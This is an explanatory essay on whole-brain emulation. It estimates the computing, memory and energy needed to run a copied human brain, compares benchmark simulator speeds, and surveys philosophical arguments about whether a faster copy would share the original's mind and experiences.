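The roboticist Hans Moravec described this trade-off in an essay on Edge. At each of the retina's million or so effective pixels, dozens of neurons check for a visible boundary about ten times a second. Efficient computer vision programs need a little over 100 calculations for a similar check. Moravec assumed that neurons elsewhere in the brain do about as much computation, and concluded that a computer could match the whole brain with roughly 100 trillion (10¹⁴) calculations a second.

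That figure assumes that programmers replace every few hundred neurons with a piece of efficient code. Representing each neuron separately rules out such shortcuts and takes more computing power, perhaps a lot more, but programmers then don't have to search for the efficient code. Moravec thought that, given good neuron models and a wiring diagram, AI would need only "instrumentally- and computationally-daunting work".

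His estimate comes to about 1,000 calculations a second for each neuron. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the simplest model of a pulsing neuron takes 4 to 40 operations per simulated millisecond, or 4,000 to 40,000 a second, not counting synapses. A Hodgkin–Huxley model, which tracks the opening and closing of ion channels, takes from a few hundred to well over a thousand operations per millisecond. So a builder who copies the neurons of an edge detector without knowing that they detect edges might need from four to more than a thousand times as much computation.

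Byrnes similarly says that researchers who understood the brain's learning algorithms could rewrite them in whatever form runs most efficiently on ordinary chips. He agrees that a copy made without this understanding would need far more computing power. He also thinks it plausible that the brain's algorithms are close to the best possible. If so, further changes to the rewritten version, such as leaving out the sense of smell, might reduce the computing power needed by less than a factor of ten.

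Both arguments rely on shortcuts that researchers have found in only a few places. Engineers know how to detect edges with little computation, but nobody knows whether the work of the prefrontal cortex can be done with equally little. If not, understanding the prefrontal cortex would save much less computation.

### The price of each level

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated in 2008 what it would take to run a human brain at normal speed at each of their levels of detail:

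| Level | What the model tracks | Operations per second | Memory (terabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 50 |
| 4 | Pulsing neurons and their connections | 10¹⁸ | 8,000 |
| 5 | Electrical state of each neuron's compartments | 10²² | 10,000 |
| 6 | Concentrations of small molecules as well | 10²⁵ | 10⁶ |
| 7 | Concentrations of proteins as well | 10²⁶ | 10⁷ |
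| 8 | States of protein complexes | 10²⁷ | 10⁸ |
| 9 | Locations of those complexes | 10³⁰ | 10⁹ |
| 10 | Individual molecules | 10⁴³ | 3 × 10¹⁴ |

The workshop favoured levels 4 to 6. If level 4 is enough but cautious builders choose level 6, they will do ten million times as much computation as necessary. The step from level 4 to level 5 alone needs only a quarter more memory but 10,000 times as many operations.

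On their optimistic trend, a million dollars would have bought a level 4 computer by 2019, which was much too hopeful. The supercomputer El Capitan reached about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ operations a second in 2024, and machines of that class typically cost around $600 million.

Zanichelli and colleagues still call the hardware requirements "radically uncertain". They worked out two examples, a simple one with single-point neurons and another with five-compartment Hodgkin–Huxley neurons and synapses that weaken with use and recover. They found that one modern graphics chip could simulate a fly's brain and a fairly small cluster could simulate a mouse's. A human brain would need a very large cluster, like the first version of Colossus, a 100,000-chip AI system in Tennessee with a theoretical peak of about 10²⁰ operations a second.

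By the 2008 figures, a machine with that peak could run a level 4 brain at k = 100, but a level 5 brain at only a hundredth of normal speed. The computing requirement could be higher than in even the more complex example, because a realistic neuron might need hundreds of compartments. Both examples leave out neuromodulators and long-term plasticity, so neither brain could form a new memory.

### How fast brain models run

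The standard speed test for brain simulators is a model of the tissue under one square millimetre of cortex, with 77,169 neurons and about 300 million synapses. *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) describes how research groups have competed to run it faster. Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026) hold the current record, reported in *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators*. They ran the model 22.7 times faster than real time on four Graphcore IPUs, AI chips that each have 1,472 cores with a small memory beside every core.

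| Model | Hardware | Real-time factor |
|---|---|---|
| Cortical tissue, 77,169 neurons | SpiNNaker, a brain-inspired computer (2018) | 20 |
| The same | SpiNNaker, with better software (2019) | 1.0 |
| The same | Two computers with ordinary processors (2022) | 0.53 |
| The same | One graphics card (2023) | 0.27 |
| The same | 35 reconfigurable chips (2023) | 0.05 |
| The same | Four IPUs (2026) | 0.044 |
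| Female fly's brain, about 140,000 neurons | Ordinary processor | 4.4–14 |
| The same | 12 Loihi 2 chips (2025) | 0.054–5.8 |
| Male fly's nervous system, 166,700 neurons | One reconfigurable chip (2026) | 0.87 |
| Mouse cortex, 9 million detailed neurons | Fugaku supercomputer (2025) | About 32 |
| Random network, 1.86 billion neurons | K computer (2013) | 2,482 |
| Human-scale network, 86 billion neurons | 14,000 graphics chips (2024) | 120 |

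Every model in the table that runs faster than real time has fewer than 200,000 neurons. A human brain has over a million times as many neurons as the cortical model.

The speed of the fly simulation on Loihi 2, an Intel chip whose parts exchange pulses as neurons do, varies widely with how active the brain is. Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, ran the model that Shiu and colleagues had built. When they stimulated the sugar neurons, only about 0.3% of the brain became active, and the chips simulated a second of activity in 0.054 seconds, nearly 19 times faster than real time. When every neuron fired five times a second, simulating a second took 0.95 seconds, and at 40 times a second it took 5.8 seconds. The original model has no activity at rest, and correcting that fault could remove most of the speed-up.

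The mouse simulation has more biological detail than the others. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* reports that it has 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions. The simulation ran on 145,728 of Fugaku's nodes (the separate computers that make up a supercomputer) and took about 32 seconds to compute each second of cortical activity.

The largest models have the right number of neurons for a human brain, but not the right connections. Asimov Press notes that the 2024 model had only about 600 synapses per neuron, five to ten times too few. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, September 2026) reports a simulation with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on the LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen. Brain scans determined how densely its regions connect, but the individual connections are random. The mathematician Thomas Nowotny, quoted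 in Tangermann's *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer*, says researchers can make simulations the size of a brain but can't simulate the brain itself.

BrainScaleS-2, a small machine from Heidelberg University similar to the device Drexler imagined, already reaches k = 1,000. It has physical circuits whose voltages behave like those of neurons, and the sizes of their components make them run about 1,000 times faster than biology. Each chip has only 131,072 synapses, so Schöfmann and colleagues calculate that the cortical model would need more than 2,000 chips. A system with 100 trillion synapses would need about 760 million chips, and the signals between them would also have to travel 1,000 times faster than those in a brain.

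### Waiting for the slowest core

Most of these computers spend little of their time on arithmetic. LineShine sustained 24 quadrillion operations a second during the human-scale run, about 1% of the theoretical peak of the nodes it used. Fugaku sustained an estimated 7 quadrillion on the mouse cortex, less than 2% of its peak. If Colossus reached a similarly small share of its peak, its level 4 brain would run at about normal speed instead of 100 times faster.

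At each step in the IPU version, each core updates its neurons and notes which have fired. The cores then send one another lists of these pulses. Each core looks up which of its synapses the pulses have reached and adds their effects to the right neurons at the right delays. Updating the neurons takes the least time, while looking up synapses takes the most because they are scattered through memory and few are active at once.

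All the cores must finish a step before any can begin the next. Schöfmann and colleagues estimate that each of the 35,328 threads (separate streams of calculation) handles an average of 2.7 active synapses per step. The busiest thread handles about 18, and the others must wait for it to finish.

The steps also have to be short, since large ones would blur the timing of pulses. Sandberg and Bostrom give a formula for the computing cost of one simulated second:

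cost = c_U · N/dt + c_P · F · N · p

N is the number of neurons, dt the length of a time step, F how often each neuron fires, and p the number of synapses per neuron. c_U is the computation needed to update a neuron once, and c_P is the computation needed to deliver one pulse to one synapse. With steps of 0.1 milliseconds, each neuron needs 10,000 updates per simulated second. If it fires once a second and has 10,000 synapses, it also causes 10,000 deliveries in that second. Halving the step doubles the number of updates but doesn't change the number of deliveries.

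At 22.7 times normal speed, the IPUs complete a 0.1-millisecond step in 4.4 microseconds. At k = 1,000 they would have only 0.1 microseconds, but on LineShine a signal takes 1.07 microseconds just to cross one link of the network. Longer delays in the brain give the computer more time, because a pulse that takes 20 milliseconds to reach another region doesn't have to arrive in the next step. Feng and colleagues use that time to send such pulses while the processors do other work. But the extra time shrinks as k rises, and connections between neighbouring neurons provide little to begin with.

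This is why adding processors may not help. When Schöfmann and colleagues went from four IPUs to eight, each core had less to do but the pulses had further to travel, and the speed-up fell from 22.7 to 15.6. *NeuroRing* (2026) also identifies distributing pulses as the main difficulty with this model. It mentions an earlier cluster of 432 reconfigurable chips that ran the model only four times faster than real time, whereas a later system with 35 chips and better pulse routing reached 20 times.

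Supercomputers are much better at running bigger brains than at running a given brain faster. When Feng and colleagues made the model 128 times larger and used 128 times as many nodes, LineShine's time per run barely changed. When they kept the model at half a human brain, using four times as many nodes made it run about 3.7 times faster. Doubling the nodes again made it only another 1.5 times faster, because communication then took longer than the calculations running alongside it.

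The problem has grown. Zanichelli and colleagues report that every two years, the peak arithmetic speed of hardware has roughly tripled, while the rate of data transfer to and from memory has grown by a factor of 1.6 and the rate between chips by a factor of 1.4.

### Savings that need no theory

Some ways of reducing the computation a brain model needs don't depend on knowing what its circuits do. Wang and colleagues simulated the fly's brain more than four times faster by using steps of 1 millisecond instead of 0.1, although they had to round its 1.8-millisecond delays to 2. Programmers can also update synapses only when a pulse arrives, instead of at every step. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that this cuts the total work by several orders of magnitude, though it helps less when the brain is more active.

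Builders can also store numbers less precisely, but they need a good way to tell whether they have lost too much precision. Ye (2026), in *FPGAFly*, fitted the male fly's whole nervous system onto one inexpensive reconfigurable chip. Each neuron's state took up 41 bits, slightly too many for the chip's memory, so Ye devised a 24-bit code that rounds only unusual values. Only 42% of the pulses still occurred at exactly the same moments, but the overall rise and fall of activity hardly changed.

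Ye also tested a cruder 24-bit code by having the model recognise 10,000 handwritten digits, with a separately trained program reading its activity. The cruder code suppressed 63% of the pulses and wrecked the normal pattern of activity, yet the model's score rose from 86.9% to 87.8%. Anyone who looked only at the score would have chosen the cruder code. Ye could detect the damage by comparing the results with those of the more precise model, but the builders of the first human emulation would have no such model for comparison.

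### Synapses that change

Memory is the other large requirement. Each synapse in the IPU simulation takes up seven bytes, so the 100 trillion in a human brain would fill 700 terabytes. An IPU has about 0.9 gigabytes of memory, so storing the synapses alone would take nearly 800,000 IPUs.

Feng and colleagues save most of this memory by not storing the synapses. When a neuron fires, a random number generator recreates its connections from a fixed seed, so they are the same every time. This and a more compact index cut memory use to 22% of its previous level. Eugene Izhikevich used a similar method in 2005 to simulate 100 billion neurons on 27 processors, although one simulated second took 50 days. Sandberg and Bostrom considered that method unsuitable for emulation. A real person's synapses don't come from a random number generator, so a copy has to store every one.

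The trick also fails if synapses change, as they must for the copy to learn. Each learning synapse needs its own record, which the computer must both read and rewrite. Many learning rules depend on when the neurons on both sides last fired, so the computer must store those times too. If new connections can form, it also needs spare memory for them. The IPU software fixes the size of every list in advance, so Schöfmann and colleagues suggest reserving extra space or capping the number of new connections.

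The fly models, the human-scale LineShine model and the cortical model that holds the speed record all have fixed synapses. A 2007 simulation suggests that simulating learning is practical in small networks. A supercomputer with 4,096 processors ran 8 million simple neurons at a tenth of normal speed, with synapses that changed according to the timing of pulses. BrainScaleS-2 also has small processors that adjust its synapses as it runs.

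Researchers who study learning especially need speed, because learning can take days or weeks of brain time. At 22.7 times normal speed, the IPUs simulate a day of brain time in about an hour. Other researchers hope to reach 100 times normal speed.

### Fifteen megawatts

Drexler estimated the power needed to run a mind a million times faster than a person's. He assumed that the brain uses about 15 watts and that the machine would use the same energy per operation. Running a million times faster would then take a million times the power, or 15 megawatts. He pictured a block of sapphire the size of a coffee mug, with cooling channels that discharge three tons of nearly boiling water a minute.

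This mind would do a year of eight-hour working days in about ten seconds, using about 42 kilowatt-hours of electricity, which costs about four dollars at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. Its hardware must be small because, at this speed, a one-millisecond delay in the brain becomes one nanosecond, in which light travels only 30 centimetres.

Existing chips are far less efficient than Drexler assumed. The IPUs use 13 billionths of a joule each time a pulse reaches a synapse. If 100 trillion synapses each received 3.2 pulses a second, the average in the cortical model, they would use about 4 megawatts at normal speed. At k = 1,000 they would use 4 gigawatts, as much as four large nuclear reactors produce, and at k = 1,000,000 they would use more than the world's electricity supply. These figures are for a level 4 brain without learning, and they assume that efficiency doesn't fall as the system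 grows. Hackaday's *The Challenges Of Simulating A Human Brain On A Supercomputer* (2026) gives a similar impression, reporting an estimate that Leonardo Booster, a 6-megawatt supercomputer in Italy, could simulate a network with about a tenth of the human cortex's connections.

Hanson has considered how these costs change with speed. Grace (2015), in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, explains his reasoning. An emulation that runs twice as fast needs about twice as much computing power, but it still has only one brain's worth of memory to store. If computing costs c per hour at normal speed and memory costs m, an emulation with speed-up k costs

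ck + m per hour of outside time, or c + m/k per hour of its own time.

Slowing an emulation down saves money until memory becomes the main expense. Hanson's middle estimate for that point is a ten-billionth of human speed, though his range covers eight orders of magnitude. Running an emulation faster costs more per day but slightly less per thought, because each thought occupies memory for less time.

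On this reasoning, the money needed to run an emulation at human speed for 1,000 years could instead buy the same amount of thinking in one year. But the formula holds only while doubling the hardware doubles the speed, and the results from LineShine and the IPUs show where that stops being true. The formula also assumes that memory can be bought separately. A brain running near human speed needs its synapses in fast memory close to the processors, which costs much more than disk storage.

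### Would the first copy be slow?

Sandberg and Bostrom expected even early emulations to run close to real time. They pointed out that most brain models of the time ran 100 to 1,000 times slower than real time because researchers chose the largest model their computers could handle, not because anything prevented faster ones. This still seems accurate. A team with 14,000 graphics chips could have simulated a much smaller brain much faster, but chose a human-sized one.

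For a human mind at k = 1,000, though, the 2024 model would have to run 120,000 times faster. If speed tripled every two years, as peak arithmetic has done, that would take about 21 years. If speed grew only as fast as the bandwidth between chips, it would take about 70. If the copy needed level 5 detail, the further factor of 10,000 would add 17 years at the faster rate or 55 at the slower one. These extrapolations are crude, and better chip designs could beat them, as the IPUs did by moving memory next to the cores.

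How fast the first accurate copy runs depends largely on whether computing power, the scan or the neuron models are ready last. If it is computing power, the builders will start the first copy as soon as any machine can run it, and it will be slow and enormously expensive. If it is the scan or the neuron models, computers may have improved so much by then that the copy can run fast from the start. Byrnes and Koene give good reasons to think that the neuroscience will take a long time, which makes a fast first copy more likely than the present speeds suggest.

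So copying without understanding could produce a fast human mind, but on anything like today's hardware the mind would run slowly. Its owners could try to simplify it, but at 1/120 of normal speed, they would need four months after each change to watch it live through one day.

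## Whether a faster copy would still have the same mind

Suppose engineers run a good copy of somebody's brain at k = 1,000, in a virtual body and world that keep pace with it. The copy goes through the same sequence of states as the original brain would in the same circumstances, so it recalls the same childhood, loses its temper at the same remarks and learns as much from each day of its own time. Some philosophers think this is enough to make it the same kind of mind. Others think a mind also depends on what it is made of, on how long its thoughts take, or on feelings that a copy might lack.

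### A mind as a pattern of causes

Functionalists define a mental state by what causes it, what it causes, and how it interacts with other states. The belief that it is raining, for instance, usually comes from seeing or hearing rain, and makes a person who wants to stay dry pick up an umbrella. On this view, any state that plays this role is that belief, whether it occurs in neurons or in silicon. Colombo (2026), in *Computational Theory of Mind*, defines the closely related computational theory of mind as the claim that the mind is a computing system. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind*, this was the orthodox view for many years, but rival theories have challenged it more recently.

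In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) precisely defines the functional organisation that two minds must share. It consists of a number of components, the possible states of each, and the rules by which each component's next state depends on the previous states of all of them and on the system's inputs. The rules also determine the outputs. The definition does not include how long each change of state takes, so a copy that follows the same rules 1,000 times faster seems to have the same organisation.

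Chalmers describes organisation in enough detail to determine how a system is disposed to behave, and behaviour in the ordinary world depends on speed, so a faster copy may not count as having the same organisation. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, notes that the two systems must be in corresponding states at corresponding times. A fast copy fails this test if corresponding times must be the same times, but passes if one second of the copy's time can correspond to 1,000 seconds of the original's. Both philosophers were mainly concerned with changes of material, so their definitions don't settle the matter.

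### Replacing neurons one at a time

A copy with the same organisation might still have different experiences, or none. Chalmers argues against this with a thought experiment about gradual replacement:

1. Suppose that a silicon duplicate of your brain has the same organisation as yours but no experience at all.
2. There could then be a series of brains between yours and the duplicate. In the first, a chip replaces a single neuron and does exactly the same job. Chips replace more neurons at each step until none are left, and the organisation never changes.
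3. Somewhere along the series, experience must disappear, either suddenly or gradually.
4. It is implausible that it disappears suddenly, because replacing one neuron would then switch off a whole field of vivid experience.
5. It is also implausible that it fades, because someone in the middle of the series would be rational and conscious but wrong about nearly everything they were experiencing.
6. So the duplicate probably has experience after all.

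The argument depends mostly on step 5. Chalmers imagines Joe, whose brain is half silicon, at a basketball game. Joe sees only a tepid pink where you would see bright red, but he praises the bright red uniforms, because his brain has the same organisation as yours. He also sincerely believes he is seeing bright red. People with some kinds of brain damage insist that they can see when they are blind, but their reasoning is impaired and Joe's isn't.

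The philosopher John Searle suggested that someone in Joe's position might realise what was happening but be unable to say so. Chalmers replies that nothing in the brain could correspond to a new thought such as "I'm going blind", because the remaining neurons are doing what they always did and the chips are doing what the replaced neurons did.

Chalmers uses a second thought experiment to show that the duplicate's experiences are also of the same kind as yours. Suppose that silicon made you see blue where you now see red. Surgeons could then install a silicon backup for part of your visual system, with a switch between the two circuits. As they flipped the switch, your experience of an apple would change from red to blue and back, but you would notice nothing. Chalmers finds it even harder to believe that you could miss this change than to believe Joe's case, although Mogensen reports that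 Chalmers now thinks the argument about Joe is stronger.

Chalmers acknowledges that neither argument is a proof. The philosopher Ned Block objects to the claim that nothing is wrong with Joe's mind. He argues that if Joe's beliefs about his own experience are all false, the way he forms them has gone badly wrong, even if his brain's organisation is normal. Mogensen describes this objection sympathetically but suspects that the argument could be repaired.

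Mogensen's own reply is that the middle of the series may be vague. Suppose that seeing the game is a particular pattern of activity across a whole brain, and that only neural tissue counts as a brain. When half the neurons have been replaced, there may be no fact about whether the thing in Joe's head is still a brain. There would then be no fact about whether Joe has your vivid experience, but he would definitely not have a faint one. Experience would neither fade in Chalmers's sense nor vanish when any particular neuron is replaced.

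This shows that someone can think experience requires living tissue without believing in anyone as confused as Joe. It gives little reason to hold that view, and Mogensen only sets out to show that the argument against the view can fail.

### From new material to a new speed

Chalmers realised that his argument about the switch does not fully cover changes of speed. A circuit that runs 1,000 times faster than the rest of the brain can't take over from a normal one, because its signals would arrive at the wrong times. He answers that surgeons could use a slowed-down version of the fast circuit. That leaves only the possibility that speed by itself alters experience, which he thinks would be quite arbitrary.

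His argument about Joe can be adapted to fill much of this gap. A silicon copy starts at normal speed in a virtual arena, and each step makes both the copy and the arena 1% faster. It takes about 700 steps to reach k = 1,000. The copy praises the bright red uniforms at every step, and its reasoning is never impaired. If its experience faded, some of the intermediate copies would be as mistaken about their experience as Joe is about his.

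The argument about the switch can also be adapted to speed. Programmers could change the speed of the copy and the arena together mid-game. If this changed how the uniforms looked to the copy from red to blue, the copy would fail to notice a striking change in its own experience.

Mogensen's reply is harder to use here, because the material stays the same and it never becomes unclear whether the copy is a brain. An opponent would need some other property that gradually disappears as the speed rises. They might claim, for example, that experience requires neurons to fire in a rhythm of about 40 cycles a second. The fast copy's rhythm is 40,000 cycles a second, but it has the same relation to everything else in the copy's brain. The opponent would have to explain why the number of cycles per ordinary second matters.

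Chalmers is committed to much larger changes of speed. In one version of his argument, a single person does the work of every neuron in turn and records the neurons' states on paper. He thinks the whole system would have experiences. If that person updated one neuron a second, updating a human brain once would take about 2,700 years. If each update of the brain simulated 0.1 milliseconds of activity, this mind would run about 860 trillion times slower than an ordinary human mind.

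### Does a thought have to take a certain time?

Tim van Gelder and Robert Port argued in 1995 that real time is essential to thinking. They were criticising models that treat thought as step-by-step manipulation of symbols. Such a model gives the order of the steps but may not include how long each takes. Van Gelder and Port preferred to describe a mind as a dynamical system, a set of quantities that change together and continuously affect one another.

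Port (2000), in *Dynamical Systems Hypothesis in Cognitive Science*, describes an experiment with infants. An adult repeatedly hides a toy under one cover, A, and lets the baby find it, then hides it under another cover, B, while the baby watches. Babies of about 9 to 12 months often still reach for A. The psychologist Jean Piaget thought they lacked a proper idea of objects. In a newer model by Esther Thelen and colleagues, the earlier reaches leave a bias towards A that fades with time. If the adult waits before the final trial, the baby is less likely to make the mistake.

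Suppose the bias takes ten seconds to fade. In a copy of the baby running at k = 1,000, it fades in ten milliseconds. If an ordinary adult hides the toy, the bias will be gone before the next trial, so the fast baby may avoid the mistake. If the adult, the toy and the covers are all simulated at the baby's speed, the fast baby reaches for A just as the original did.

Weiskopf (2004), in *The Place of Time in Cognition*, disputes a claim he finds in van Gelder and Port's argument, that a mind is in a new cognitive state at practically every instant. He agrees that the brain is always changing physically, but argues that a chemical drifting slightly further across a synapse need not change the person's thoughts. Van Gelder and Port also appeal to skills such as tennis, which they think require cognitive states as finely varied as the movements of the ball. Weiskopf replies that a player only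 has to distinguish shots well enough to return them, and that much of thinking consists of discarding detail.

The other claim is that the timing of mental events affects how well a creature copes. Weiskopf accepts this but denies that it makes symbolic models inadequate, because researchers can add to them an estimate of how long each step takes. Van Gelder's favourite dynamical model of decision-making also relies on such an estimate. It includes a number, h, for the time a person takes to compare one pair of possible consequences, and its designers chose h to fit experimental results.

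If Weiskopf is right, how long a thought takes depends on the machinery that produces it, and a faster machine can have the same thought. Someone who divided 256 by 16 in their head twice as fast would still be doing the same division. Weiskopf also points out that if a mental state depended on the fine details of its timing, hardly any two creatures could share one. Some of a child's mental processes speed up until adolescence as the nerve fibres gain insulation, and few people would say that this changes the kind of beliefs the child has.

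Weiskopf's reply doesn't rule out that minds are dynamical systems. But the case for a fast copy doesn't depend on ruling this out, because the derivation for a uniform speed-up began with a differential equation, the kind of mathematics that dynamical theorists recommend.

Finger-wagging is another of their standard examples. The neuroscientist Scott Kelso asked people to wag both index fingers in time with a metronome. At low speeds they can keep the fingers either in step or exactly out of step, but above a certain speed they strongly favour one of these patterns. If the shift happens at two wags a second in the original person, it happens at 2,000 a second in a copy with a virtual body at k = 1,000, which is the same point relative to everything else in the copy's life.

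Dynamical theorists could object that software calculates in separate steps, whereas a brain changes continuously. Port thinks any digital simulation can reproduce a continuous process only up to a certain level of temporal detail. That may be a good objection to software minds, but it applies equally at normal speed. The theorists' emphasis on the body and the world raises a bigger difficulty for fast minds. Port tends to deny that thinking can be separated from either, and his examples include dancing to music. For him, a fast brain in a slow world would be part of a different system from the original brain in the same world.

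### The world sets deadlines

Dennett (1987), in *Fast Thinking*, reaches a similar conclusion without giving up the computational view. He imagines two machines that run the same program, one a million times slower and built of beer cans and string. They have the same abilities in one sense, but only the fast machine can guide a body through the real world. Dennett thinks we may therefore say that the fast machine literally has a mind and the slow one doesn't.

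Dennett argues that a creature's speed matters only in relation to events around it, because it has to work out what is important in its surroundings in time to act on it. If those events happened a hundred times more slowly, the creature could slow down by the same factor and lose nothing. He doesn't claim that something mysterious happens above a certain speed. He remarks that slowing down the outside world would have the same effect, "if that made sense", and it does make sense for an emulation in a virtual world.

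By this standard, a copy running at 1/120 of normal speed could have a mind in an equally slow virtual world, but not in a robot on a real street. If a ball took one second to reach the robot, the copy would have time for only about eight milliseconds of thought. But it seems odd that moving a copy from a virtual world to a robot could take away its mind while it was remembering its childhood. Dennett mentions patients with Parkinson's disease whose brains may be very slow but otherwise normal. Their condition is crippling, but nobody concludes that they have no minds. His argument explains practical intelligence better than it explains what it takes to have a mind.

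Most deadlines get easier for a mind that runs faster than its world. It has far longer, for example, to think about an approaching ball. But deadlines set by the mind's own processes get harder. To understand a spoken sentence, a person must remember the beginning until the end arrives. If the beginning normally fades after ten seconds, a copy at k = 1,000 loses it after ten milliseconds, before the speaker has finished the first syllable. A device that records the sentence and replays it at the copy's own speed would solve this.

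Recording doesn't help with dancing, because a dancer must respond while the music is still playing. At k = 1,000, two beats half a second apart would seem more than eight minutes apart. The copy could calculate when to move each foot, and an audience might see nothing wrong, but the copy wouldn't feel a rhythm. *In time and over time* (1998), a commentary on van Gelder's work, distinguishes symbolic reasoning, which happens "over time", from the movements of an intelligent robot, which must happen "in time". By this distinction, a fast copy could do a proof as the original would but would have to dance differently.

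Dennett also considered whether electronics could keep up with a brain. If each neuron did elaborate calculations with the molecules inside it, a computer that had to simulate those molecules might be slower than the neuron itself. He thought this unlikely but possible. The neuroscientist Rodolfo Llinás told him that a neuron could not exploit such fast calculations, because their results would have to spread through the cell by slow diffusion. If Llinás was wrong, a functionalist could accept that a fast copy would be the same mind and still doubt that anyone could build one.

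### If the copy feels nothing

The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum (2022) thinks that copying without understanding may fail because of what it leaves out. *Everything and More* deals mainly with copies made from a connectome. He points out that a copy without neuromodulators and hormones might lack much of what makes a person calm or excitable.

Whether a faster copy would have experiences depends on which theory of consciousness is right. On one theory, a mental state is conscious when the person has a thought about it. On another, it is conscious when it is available to many other processes, such as speech and reasoning. Both define consciousness by what a state does, so both allow a copy to be conscious. But on the biological theory, which Block has defended, experience requires the specific machinery of a living brain.

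Block's evidence includes an experiment in which people briefly see three rows of four letters. They can name only three or four of the twelve, but if a signal then tells them which row to report, they can name three or four letters from that row, whichever it is. Block concludes that people experience more letters than they can report, so being conscious can't be the same as being available for report. Other researchers interpret the experiment differently. Mandelbaum claims only that the biological theory is one of the few serious theories available, not that it is true.

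He therefore sees two possible problems for the builders. If the mind depends on functions below the level of the neuron, they will have to copy far more detail than a connectome contains. If the biological theory is true, no amount of detail in software will produce experience.

He then argues that a copy without feelings might do nothing:

1. To want something seems to involve feeling a certain way, so a copy without feelings might have no desires or motives.
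2. Without motives, it would not act on its own.
3. On many theories, a state counts as a belief partly because it combines with desires to produce action, so the copy might not have beliefs either.
4. Its makers would then own a giant calculator that they could neither reason with nor control, and would need a new conceptual breakthrough to get any work out of it.

If this is right, the makers would need the understanding they had hoped to avoid. But "motive" can mean either the feeling of wanting lunch or whatever in the brain makes a hungry person walk to the kitchen. A copy without the feeling might still have the second kind of motive, which would be enough to make it act.

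Suppose the biological theory is true, and the builders have modelled every relevant chemical as well as the wiring. When the virtual stomach is empty, the model's neurons respond as the original's would and send the same signals to the legs. If the copy stays in its chair, some part of the model is wrong, whether or not the copy has feelings. If it gets up, the builders can reason with it in the ordinary way. It will respond to an interesting problem or a pay rise as the original person would, even if nobody understands why.

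A copy made from wiring alone is different. It might well sit in its chair, because it lacks the chemical signals that normally get people moving. So Mandelbaum's argument combines two separate failures:

| What the builders copy | If functionalists are right | If experience needs living neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring only | Faulty motives and probably faulty experience | Faulty motives and no experience |
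| Wiring and all the relevant chemistry | Normal motives and experience | Normal behaviour but no experience |

The makers can repair an emulation's faulty motives by adding the missing chemistry. Mandelbaum goes too far when he treats this as a return to understanding how the whole brain works, because most of the extra knowledge needed is about the brain's components.

He could reply that a state without any feeling isn't really a desire, however it affects behaviour. That may be a reasonable use of the word, but then the copy doesn't need desires to work, because its unfelt substitutes make it do the same things. He allows that calculators and cars do useful things without motives, but says this is because motivated people designed and use them. An emulation wouldn't need a designer to give it goals, because it would inherit them from the person whose brain it copied.

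Feelings could make a practical difference if they affect neurons in a way the model leaves out. The simulated neurons would then respond wrongly, and builders could in principle discover this by comparing them with real ones.

The biological theory matters much more to people who want to survive as a fast copy than to those who want to employ one. If experience requires living neurons, it can't run at 1,000 times human speed, because a living neuron can't fire 100,000 times a second. Builders could still make a copy that works that fast, but it wouldn't experience anything.

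### A toothache at a thousand times the speed

If the copy does have experiences, how much does it live through in an hour of real time? At k = 1,000, it does about six weeks of thinking and will remember six weeks. The brain may judge time with special mechanisms or with the ordinary activity of its neurons. Both speed up with the rest of the copy, so its estimates of time will agree with the clocks in its virtual world.

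The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Time Perception* distinguishes the experience of how fast time passes from the experience of how long things last. The copy wouldn't feel that its life was rushing by, since its thoughts and surroundings would keep their usual pace relative to each other. People who agree about this can still disagree about how long its experiences really last. Arstila, in *The Time of Experience and the Experience of Time*, also separates the experienced time of events from their objective time.

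Suppose the copy has a toothache for an hour of its own time, which is 3.6 seconds by an ordinary clock. A functionalist will probably say it has suffered for an hour, because it has gone through every thought and wince that an hour of toothache involves. Someone who measures experience by physical time will say it has suffered for 3.6 seconds but believes it was an hour.

Chalmers's argument about Joe suggests that a rational mind is unlikely to be so wrong about its own experience. The argument is weaker here than it was for colours, because people often misjudge how long things last, especially when they are bored or frightened. But those mistakes are much smaller than a factor of 1,000. Anyone who measures the length of an experience by the ordinary clock must also accept that running the copy on a slower computer makes its toothache worse. At 1/120 of normal speed, an hour of toothache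 would take five days, and on this view the copy would suffer for all five days but remember only an hour.
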